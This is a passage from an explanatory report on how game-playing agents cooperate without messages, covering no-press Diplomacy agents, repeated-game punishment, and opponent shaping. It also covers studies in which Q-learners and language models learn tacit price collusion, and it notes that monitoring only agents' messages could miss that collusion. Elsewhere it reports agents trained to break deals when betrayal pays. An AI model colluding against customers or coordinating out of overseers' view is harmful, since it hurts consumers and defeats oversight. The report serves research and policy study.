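Incomplete learning explains some of DORA's trouble. A version trained without the search for variations scored 3.5% against six SearchBots. After 60,000 more training updates with that search, it scored 8.0%, so finding better orders helped even against opponents with different habits. Three experts who reviewed DORA's games without knowing which agent had played them also found ordinary mistakes, such as poor openings and a tendency to attack too many neighbours at once.

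But more training made the agent that started from human play worse against human-like opponents. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000, and its score against six DipNets fell from 45.6% to 35.9%. During self-play, the agent seems to have been replacing human habits with its own.

Anthony and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Their agents started from human play, and agents from separate runs of the same method scored between 12.7% and 14.4% against one another, close to the baseline. Starting from the same human habits probably kept the runs compatible. But their agents didn't search during play and differed from DORA in other ways, so the starting point may not be the only reason.

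It is harder to tell whether mismatched supports cause most of the loss in performance. DORA also learns to predict how its copies attack and defend, and those predictions could fail against a stranger even without any attempt to cooperate. In the two-player game, where players have no allies, an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of the time. An ordinary stranger isn't trained to exploit DORA, so this isn't a direct comparison. Counting how often supports fail between agents from different runs would help settle the question, but the published results give only scores.

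### Keeping an agent close to human play

If people are going to be among the other players, an agent can avoid inventing its own conventions by staying close to theirs. Jacob and colleagues did this with an algorithm called piKL, which they presented in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). It gives each player i the utility

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

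Here uᵢ is the expected reward, πᵢ is the player's strategy, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and τᵢ is a model of what a person would do. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the strategy departs from the human model:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)).

The number λ sets the price of departing from it. For fixed opponents, if Q(a) is the expected reward from option a, the best strategy chooses a with probability proportional to

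τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people in Italy's position support Trieste 80% of the time and attack it 20% of the time, but attacking would raise Italy's expected score by 0.02, or two percentage points. The penalty is λ × 0.22 for always supporting and λ × 1.61 for always attacking, which is higher because people attack less often. The table shows how often Italy attacks under the best strategy.

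| λ | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|
| Very large | 20% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 65% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

With a high λ, the agent copies people, including their mistakes, while a low λ makes it choose whatever earns the most reward. When two options earn exactly the same reward, the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, for any λ above zero.

This can help players choose between equilibria. Suppose people playing the support game usually expect Austria to attack, so the human model has Austria attacking 80% of the time and Italy supporting 80% of the time. Two people following these habits would succeed 68% of the time. If Austria expects Italy to follow its habit, attacking is worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and supporting is worth 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. With λ = 1, this reward strengthens Austria's habit instead of replacing it, and Austria attacks 97% of the time. By the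 same calculation, Italy supports 92% of the time, so the joint attack succeeds 89% of the time.

Jacob and colleagues found that piKL predicted human moves in no-press Diplomacy at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. This is plausible because people think ahead too, and a model that only copies their moves makes blunders they would have avoided.

### Diplodocus against 62 people

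*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes Diplodocus, which combines a modified piKL with DORA's kind of self-play. In this version of piKL, each player draws a random value of λ in every round. A high λ represents people who follow their habits, and a low λ represents people who calculate more. Diplodocus models other players as this mixture but usually plays with the lowest value, 0.0001, so it can prepare for human habits without copying human errors.

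The developers trained two versions. Diplodocus-High trained by playing with λ set to 0.01 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low by playing with λ set to 0.0001 or 0.1. They entered both in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The tournament also included DORA and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against a model that only imitates people. Each game had one agent and six people. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which power it controlled.

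| Agent | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings, which account for opponents' strength, and the ranges are one standard error. A person with an average score of 25% ranked second. Two other people matched or beat Diplodocus-High's average, but they played only one or two games. The company running the tournament also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

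Diplodocus clearly played at an expert level, but 50 games are too few to show that it was better than the best people or even better than BRBot. The evidence that it was better than BRBot is stronger in games against other agents, mostly human-like ones. In those games, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of one point.

DORA's 13% against people is surprisingly close to average, so its conventions can't have left it helpless, the way SearchBot was among six DORAs. The people varied a lot in skill and had never trained together, so they probably coordinated less closely than six copies of one agent, which put DORA at less of a disadvantage as an outsider.

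### Removing arbitrary conventions in Hanabi

Human data isn't available for every game, and it doesn't help much if the partner is another machine. Self-play agents have also done badly with people in Hanabi, where researchers have tried to stop agents from learning arbitrary conventions.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues train an agent to cooperate with a copy of itself after randomly changing labels that don't affect the game. In Hanabi, for example, each of the five colours has the same set of cards, so the colours can be renamed in 120 ways without changing the rules. A convention that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card" would fail whenever the copy's red had become blue. The agent does better by choosing a convention that works under every renaming.

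In a standard example, two players each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 if both pull the same one of nine identical levers, 0.9 if both pull the tenth, and nothing if they choose differently. Two copies trained in ordinary self-play will agree on one of the nine, but copies from separate runs will probably have chosen different ones. Other-Play shuffles the nine identical levers during training, so any strategy that uses only those levers succeeds at most one time in nine, and the agent learns to pull the tenth instead.

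| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Other-Play | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Self-play scores measure how well copies of an agent play together, and cross-play scores measure how well agents from separate training runs play together. Other-Play lowers self-play scores a little in exchange for much higher cross-play scores. But shuffling colours doesn't remove conventions that don't depend on colour. One Hanabi agent could treat any hint about a card's rank as "play this", while another could treat it as "keep this", and both conventions would work however the colours were renamed.

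*Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by Hu, Lerer, Cui and colleagues, controls how agents interpret one another's past moves. At the first level, an agent assumes that its partner chose those moves by a fixed strategy, such as acting at random, and learns the best way to play under that assumption. If the assumed strategy is random, a hint conveys only its literal content, because a random player would be just as likely to give it in any situation where it was true. At the second level, the agent interprets its partner's moves as if a first-level agent had chosen them, and so on.

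In the earlier Hanabi example, Ben's 2 had a 40% chance of being playable if he took Ann's hint literally. A first-level Ben would use that estimate. A first-level Ann would still tend to give useful hints, because even literal information helps Ben. A second-level Ben can take this into account and may decide that the card is much more likely to be playable. The hint now means more than its literal content, but the added meaning follows from the starting strategy, so separate runs that start from the same strategy should reach much the same meaning.

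These methods would be difficult to apply to Diplomacy. Hanabi's colours can be swapped without changing the game, but Austria and Italy have different neighbours, coasts and supply centres. Random play is also a poor starting point for interpreting supports, because a unit has about 26 valid orders on average, and two units acting at random would carry out a particular attack and its support only about once in 676 (26 × 26) turns. Diplodocus's developers write that methods without human data have had some success in simpler settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with people in large cooperative games.

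Avoiding arbitrary conventions can also be a disadvantage if the partner already has some. The people in Fukushima and colleagues' Hanabi games expected hints to carry more than their literal meaning. An agent that avoids such meanings may coordinate well with similar agents but disappoint an experienced human player.

### Language models take up the silent game

The language-model agent DipLLM learned its Diplomacy habits from people indirectly. Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games and used piKL, with DipNet as the human model, to identify good orders. They then fine-tuned a language model to give those orders. DipLLM reads a written description of the board and orders one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given.

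Ordering units one at a time, rather than all at once, raised the fine-tuned agent's score against six DipNets from 0.8% to 29.4%. Without fine-tuning, an agent that ordered units one at a time scored 9.9%, so general language ability was not enough, at least for the model tested.

In games among five kinds of agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0%, ahead of Cicero at 20.8%, DORA at 5.7% and DipNet at 1.8%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. None of the agents searched during these games, which makes DORA's score hard to compare with its earlier results. DipLLM also scored above the 14.3% baseline when it played against six Cicero agents that did search.

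These results show that a language model can learn strong silent play from fairly little data. They are weaker evidence of whether it can coordinate with strangers, because DipNet and Cicero also learned from human games and the main experiments had no human players. DORA, the only agent in the group trained without human data, did badly. A useful next test would be to train two versions of DipLLM on different data and put them in the same game.

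### Has any agent signalled on purpose?

Anthony and colleagues left open how agents could learn to use moves to communicate their intentions in no-press Diplomacy. Since then, experts have often described agents as signalling. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed a game in which SearchBot played Russia. He thought SearchBot and Turkey had successfully signalled an alliance, but he criticized SearchBot for later building a fleet in Sevastopol, which would warn Turkey of an attack.

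The three experts who reviewed the tournament agents disagreed about their signals. One wrote that Diplodocus-Low signalled alliances "in very human ways", while another saw "plenty of meaningless signaling supports". They were judging different games, so both may have been right. But an order can look like a message to one observer and a mistake to another, and neither can see why the agent chose it.

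BRBot is perhaps the best candidate for an agent that learned to signal. It trained by playing whole games against a model of human play, so it could gain by giving supports that made its neighbours less likely to attack. One expert described it as "hyperactively" trying to signal to everyone, and pointed out that offering friendship to all six other powers is much like offering it to none. An agent might play this way if it had learned that supports pacify people but did not favour any particular ally. The other two experts saw many orders of this kind as random or nonsensical, and they may be right.

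Xu and colleagues describe a game in which DipLLM, playing England, used armies in Burgundy and Picardy to tie down French units while its fleets attacked the poorly defended Mid-Atlantic. They call this a feint, but the armies also threatened France directly, so the orders would have made sense even if DipLLM had never considered what France would infer from them.

Researchers could test whether an agent signals on purpose by changing what the other players learn from a move without changing its effect on the board. With SearchBot, for example, they could hide Italy's latest orders from the model of human play that predicts Austria's next move. If SearchBot then supported Trieste less often, Austria's expected reaction was part of the reason for the order. If it supported Trieste just as often, it must have had some other reason.

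The studies of SearchBot, DORA, Diplodocus and DipLLM don't report such a test, so they don't show that any of these agents signals on purpose. SearchBot's payoff calculation does allow it to choose an order for the reaction it will cause. That would be signalling in a modest sense, using conventions that people already have. Inventing a new signal that a stranger would understand would be much harder, and a one-turn search based on human habits can't measure the benefit of doing so.

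## Keeping cooperation going by reward and punishment

Austria and Russia both gain by staying out of Galicia, the province between them, but either can break the peace in one turn by moving in. They can't make promises or threats in a silent game, but because they will face each other again next turn, the fear of retaliation may be enough to keep both out.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the payoffs each turn are as follows, with Austria's first.

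| | Russia stays out | Russia moves in |
|---|---|---|
| Austria stays out | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Austria moves in | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both stay out, they can use their armies elsewhere. If one moves in alone, it threatens the other's home centres. If both try to move in, they bounce and waste a turn. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which staying out is cooperating and moving in is defecting. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does, so if they play only once, both defect and each gets a payoff of 1.

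Now suppose they play the same game every turn, as if the armies went home in between. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next turn compared with this one. It is below 1 if the player is impatient or the game might end. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 on every later turn:

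5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For example, if players discount future turns only because the game might end, and the chance of another turn is 80%, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. If the chance is 40%, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the peace fails.

Neither player has to announce the threat, but both must expect it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are, so the calculation shows only that cooperation can last once both players expect it to.

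### Tit-for-tat

Permanent punishment is a harsh response to what may have been an accident. Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates on the first turn and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous with two computer tournaments around 1980, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs could not exchange messages, so each could base its choices only on the other's past moves. Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, the simplest program in either tournament, and it won both.

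Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won tournaments by cooperating with many different programs and collecting a high total score. Those wins are weaker evidence for using it in Diplomacy, where one player's gain has to come from another player.

A milder punishment also requires more patience. An opponent can defect once for 5, get 0 on the next turn by cooperating while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two turns it gets 5 instead of 3 + 3δ, so tit-for-tat deters this only if δ is at least 2/3.

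### When one player misreads a move

Russia can see what Austria did, but it may misunderstand why. Suppose both are playing tit-for-tat, and Austria moves an army to Budapest on its way to the Balkans. Budapest also borders Galicia, and Russia mistakes the move for the start of an attack.

| Turn | Austria | Russia | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Cooperates, but Russia sees an attack | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
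| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |

Each player thinks it is only answering the other's aggression, and they can continue indefinitely, averaging 2.5 per turn instead of 3. Another misreading might restore cooperation or make both defect in the same turn. If each player misreads moves at random, mistaking cooperation for defection as often as the reverse, they will eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four cells of the payoff table. Their average is then (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if they chose every move by tossing a coin. This is true even if misreadings are rare, as long as the game is long enough.

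With messages, Austria could explain where the army was going. Russia might not believe the explanation, but it would at least know there was a harmless interpretation.

Silent players can repair the damage by forgiving. Suppose both players let a defection go unpunished one time in three. After a misreading, an average of two retaliations follow before somebody forgives and both cooperate again. They can't safely forgive much more often than that. A very patient opponent who defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 3 on the next turn if the other player retaliates. If g is the probability of forgiveness, punishment deters the opponent only when

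3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g ≤ 1/3.

A player could also wait for two defections in a row before retaliating. A single misreading would then do no harm, but an opponent who noticed could defect every second turn and average 4. Alternatively, a player who defected by accident could accept the punishment without hitting back. This works if Austria realises that its own order caused the trouble, but not if it doesn't know that Russia misread the move.

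### Agents that have to learn to retaliate

Axelrod's contestants wrote retaliation into their programs, but agents that learn by trial and error have to discover it, and simple learners tend to end up defecting. Early in training, a partner's moves don't yet depend on what the agent did before. If the partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns the agent 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p more per turn than cooperating, so both agents learn to defect. Once both defect, an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1.

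Retaliation benefits a player by changing how the other player behaves. Suppose Austria cooperates with probability a after Russia cooperates, and with probability b after Russia defects. Cooperating lowers Russia's payoff by at most 2 now and raises it by at least 3δ(a − b) next turn. If the gain is larger than the loss, Russia has reason to learn to cooperate, which benefits Austria. But a simple learner in Austria's position treats Russia's strategy as fixed, so it never takes this benefit into account.

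Foerster and colleagues addressed this with a method called LOLA, which they introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A simple learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts it to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, and η is how fast the opponent learns. The step depends on θ₁, so the agent can calculate how changing its own strategy would alter what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes LOLA agents learning a strategy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They usually cooperate after the other agent cooperates and defect after it defects.

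LOLA assumes that the opponent is a simple learner, which is false when the opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. It tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) instead models the opponent as a Q-learner, an agent that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is.

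*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended the idea to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. The trained agents steered their opponents towards cooperation in a repeated stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma. They also learned to exploit opponents in other games, including the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that can shape others won't necessarily use that ability to cooperate.

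Language models can influence simple opponents even without such training. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), ordinary models set prices against a program that simply undercut its rival. The models soon learned to set a high price for the program to undercut, which kept both prices well above cost.

### Why Diplomacy is a harder case

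The threshold of 0.5 depends on the payoffs never changing and the victim of a defection always being able to retaliate. In Diplomacy, a successful attack can cause the victim to lose the units it needs for retaliation. If that loss raised the attacker's payoff during the punishment from 1 to 2, the threshold would rise to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2/3. If it raised the payoff to 3, no weight below 1 would be enough to sustain cooperation.

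Only one player can win, so two allies can both keep growing only by taking from other players. Once they have eliminated everyone else, each can gain only by taking from the other. They might still agree to a draw, but the reward for cooperating shrinks as the alliance succeeds.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain when players can foresee the end of the game. Nobody can punish a defection on a known last turn, so both players defect. They then have no future cooperation to lose by defecting on the turn before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first turn. Diplomacy usually has no fixed last turn, but a player who can win by reaching 18 centres this year has no reason to fear what an ally will do next year. If the ally expects this, it has a reason to attack first.

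In anonymous games, such as those SearchBot played on webDiplomacy, a victim of betrayal can't recognise the traitor in a later game and retaliate. Betrayal is riskier for a player who often meets the same opponents under a known name.

The other players partly offset these weaknesses. They can see every betrayal in the published orders and may refuse to support the traitor, much as some negotiating agents punish anyone who breaks an agreement. A player who betrays another might therefore lose several potential allies.

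### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Some of the best evidence that machines can sustain cooperation without communicating comes from experiments on pricing. Two competing shops face a dilemma like that of Austria and Russia. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. Economists call it tacit collusion when the threat of retaliation keeps prices high without any agreement.

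Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms could learn this for themselves. Two Q-learning algorithms sold similar products and repeatedly set prices at the same moment, choosing from 15 options. Each remembered only the last pair of prices, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it kept an estimate Q of the long-run profit, 3,375 estimates in all. After each period it updated one of them:

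Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the situation, a is the chosen price, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the new situation. The maximum is over the prices a′ available next, and α controls the speed of learning. The weight on the future, δ, was 0.95.

The algorithms had no information about demand, no instructions to collude and no way to exchange messages. They chose prices at random at first and experimented less and less over time. Each session ran until neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods.

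Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ).

π̄ is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit in the equilibrium of a single round, and πᴹ is the profit if the firms priced like a single monopolist. A gain of 0 therefore means full competition, and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

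High prices could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check this, the researchers let the algorithms finish learning and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case, both had been charging 1.78, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.9. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the long-run profits of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

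The algorithms learned to forgive rather than punish permanently. Calvano and colleagues explain that experimenting algorithms sooner or later undercut each other by accident, so permanent punishment would have trapped them in a price war. Austria and Russia need to forgive each other for much the same reason.

Two further tests support the explanation that punishment kept prices high. Algorithms with no memory, which can't punish, made only modest gains. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the gain from about 85% to 16%, and much of what remained may have come from the limited choice of prices. Adding competitors reduced the gain less, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

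Pairing trained algorithms with new partners from other sessions had a far larger effect, cutting the gain from 85% to about 20%. Like separately trained DORAs, the algorithms had learned ways of coordinating that worked only with familiar partners. But these algorithms could keep learning, and they recovered most of the gain in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

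In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rewrote the experiment's software in another programming language and confirmed both the profit gains and the price wars. The main dispute is whether the result matters in practice. In *Artificial Collusion* (*Management Science*), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that Q-learning learns to collude far too slowly for a firm to benefit. They also object that the experiment commits both competitors to the same algorithm.

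The objection that learning takes too long is strong. With typical settings, it took about 850,000 periods, or roughly eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. The test with new partners suggests this would help only partly, since the algorithms would still need time to adjust to their real competitors.

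Language models largely avoid the problem because they need no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for 300 periods in a similar market. Each model received all past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion, retaliation or whether the competitor was a machine. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. An updated version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2.

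Prices stayed above the competitive level when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, but a small change to stress long-term profit instead raised them further. This change also made the models write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war, after which the model set substantially higher prices. The models also tended to respond to a competitor's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, though their response weakened each period.

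In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well collusion survives when the sellers differ. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, as the sellers, and varied how far ahead each was told to look and how much of its competitors' price history it could see.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
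| Two short-sighted models | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The short-sighted models behaved as the theory predicts for players who care little about the future. The Q-learner's score depended on whether it could keep learning during the test, but either way the pair never settled into stable collusion. A difference in model size did little harm, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Surprisingly, three sellers did better than two, though they took longer. Five failed to sustain high prices.

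How a firm sets up its model also affects prices. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, sellers offered identical products and the cheapest got all the customers. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up close to the competitive price. Language models playing against copies of themselves kept prices high when they saw the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and chose a new price every period. Prices fell when the models saw only a summary of their own results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods.

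Real markets also provide some evidence. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This fits tacit collusion, though such data can't show what the software was doing as clearly as a forced price cut can.

### Why the law has trouble with silence

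Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts interpret this as requiring an agreement. If two firms keep their prices high because each independently concludes that a price war would hurt them both, their prices aren't illegal under this section, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms left no evidence of an agreement, since nobody had told them to collude and they had never communicated.

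The recent American cases mostly concern competitors who use the same pricing service, a less silent arrangement. In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), hotel guests accused several Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through software from Cendyn. According to the complaint, the hotels continuously gave the software private data on prices and occupancy, and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no plausible agreement among the hotels, but the appeals court revived it on 29 July 2026.

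The Third Circuit kept the requirement of an agreement. It repeated that parallel behaviour isn't enough and that plaintiffs who rely on circumstantial evidence need "plus factors". These include a motive to conspire, actions that would make no sense in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. The ruling allows the case to proceed but doesn't establish that the hotels broke the law.

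It was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim past this stage, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). In 2025, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among the courts that claims of an agreement among the software's users may survive if the algorithm used a common pool of competitors' private data, but are otherwise likely to fail.

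Enforcers have taken a similar approach. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go. He also said that in a criminal case the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. A federal court has blocked part of a New York law regulating rent-setting algorithms, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

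A test based on pooled private data would not catch the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, which saw only each other's public prices. The researchers suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm, test it in a simulated market, and force a price cut to see whether the algorithm retaliates, which they can't do with a human manager. But retaliation wouldn't by itself prove an agreement, so the law might have to change before such a test could decide a case.

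### Cooperation at other people's expense

The sellers in these experiments cooperate with each other, which harms their customers, much as an alliance in Diplomacy harms the other players. Banning messages therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will compete, and an observer who monitors only their messages could miss the cooperation.

Hiding the agents' moves from one another may do more to prevent collusion than banning messages. Agents must see a defection to punish it, which is probably why the algorithms with no memory and the language models with unequal data colluded less. No-press Diplomacy bans messages but publishes every order, so players can still see defections.

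## How much cooperation is lost without messages

People who play Diplomacy in silence support other powers' units about as often as people who can talk, but their support decides far fewer fights. The comparison uses old game records, and the players chose whether to join a silent game. Researchers have also switched messages on or off in experiments with AI agents, people in laboratories and language models. Their estimates of the loss range from almost none to nearly all of the cooperation.

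### Support for other powers in human games

Paquette and colleagues calculated the share of support orders that went to another power's unit, and the share of those that were decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them. The last column of the table is the product of the two shares.

| Players | Supports for another power | Decisive share of these | Decisive foreign supports per 100 supports |
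|---|---|---|---|
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1 |
| People, public press | 11.8% | 12.1% | 1.4 |
| People, press | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 |
| DipNet, with self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5 |

By this measure, silent players gave each other about a third as much decisive help as players who could exchange private messages.

The measure can miss cooperation or count it where there is none. When Italy supports Austria's fleet in Trieste as a sign of goodwill, the order counts as indecisive even if it wins Austria over. Silent players rely more on such gestures, so some of their indecisive supports probably worked. A decisive support doesn't always involve cooperation either, since England might support a German army that is holding its ground just to keep Russia out. The figures are also shares of all support orders, so the loss per game would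 be different if silent players order more or fewer supports in total.

A bigger problem is that nobody assigned players to the variants at random. The collection has 33,279 no-press games and 105,266 press games, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but differences between the players might. Only 1,290 games used public press, and that variant may attract unusual players.

If the groups are comparable, most of the benefit of talking in Diplomacy comes from private messages. Public messages raise the rate of decisive support from 1.1 to 1.4, while private ones raise it to 3.4. This is plausible because a public message would warn the target of an attack.

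The DipNet figures come from 1,000 silent games per version, with the same version playing all seven powers. The version that only imitated people supported other powers half as often as people did in silent games, but a slightly larger share of its support was decisive. One possible reason is that it learned mostly from press games. Further training by self-play made support for other powers more common but about half as likely to be decisive.

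Paquette and colleagues also tested a version that couldn't see the board. It gave 12.1% of its supports to other powers, but only 0.62% of those were decisive. The decisive share was about 12 times as high for people playing without messages, so they were probably coordinating to some extent rather than just supporting foreign units at random.

### Deals between identical agents

Kramár and colleagues took an agent that Anthony and colleagues had trained for the silent game and gave some copies a way to make deals about the next turn. They tested two protocols for making these deals. Each deal was between two powers, and at first the agents had to keep their deals.

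In the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only possible deal is peace. Each agent decides whether to offer peace to each of the others, and two agents have a deal if both offer it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. Peace between Austria and Italy would let both move units away from their border, but it wouldn't settle who should attack Munich.

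In the Propose-Choose protocol, a plan specifies the order for every unit belonging to two agents. Each agent can propose one plan to each of the others, then chooses a single plan from those it has proposed or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same plan. Each agent therefore has at most one partner per turn, and a recipient is unlikely to choose a plan that mostly benefits its proposer.

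To judge a deal, an agent simulates the next turn many times, with and without the deal, and estimates each side's chance of winning from the positions that result. It looks for deals that come close to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

(Vᵢ(deal) − Vᵢ(no deal)) × (Vⱼ(deal) − Vⱼ(no deal)).

In the support game, each player expects 1.2 without a deal. "Austria attacks" gives a product of (3 − 1.2) × (2 − 1.2) = 1.44, and "Italy attacks" gives the same. If both agents say they would accept either plan but rank the two differently, the protocol breaks the tie by picking one at random. Austria and Italy would then get an average of 2.5 each, as they would from tossing a coin.

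Kramár and colleagues ran games in which one to six players were talkers and the rest were silent copies of them. Talkers who could agree on exact plans won up to 2.49 times as often as silent players, and those who could make peace deals won up to 56% more often. Each ratio comes from 10,000 games. The advantage grew with the number of talkers because each had more possible partners.

These ratios measure how bad it is to be silent when others can make deals. The largest ones presumably come from games with six talkers and one silent player. If we ignore draws, a ratio of 2.49 means that the silent player wins 1/(6 × 2.49 + 1), or about 6.3% of games, while each talker wins about 15.6%. With no messages at all, each player would win an average of 14.3%, so the talkers gain little and the silent player loses more than half of its wins. The ratios can't show how much cooperation is lost when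 none of the seven players can talk, because a win for one is always a loss for the others.

Binding deals also aren't cheap talk. When Kramár and colleagues let agents break their deals, some exploited the others. The more sophisticated kind assumed its partner would keep a deal, simulated several possible orders of its own, including ones that broke the deal, and chose the best. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

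Punishment removed most of this advantage, as in the repeated games of the previous section. Some agents refused to deal with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others chose orders that maximised their own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most players punished in this second way, deviators won less often than the punishers.

The researchers then trained a deviator to choose when to break its deals in games against six punishers. It learned to wait until betrayal would bring a large gain and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept 99.7 to 99.8% of its deals and won only 1.0 to 1.7% more often than the punishers. In the few games where it broke a peace deal, it did so on turn 82 of about 101 on average, and it won about 53% of those games.

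Non-binding deals can be nearly as reliable as binding ones if most players punish those who break them. The punishing agents behave exactly like the original talkers until someone breaks a deal, so they should keep most of the talkers' advantage over silent players.

### Cicero with and without its messages

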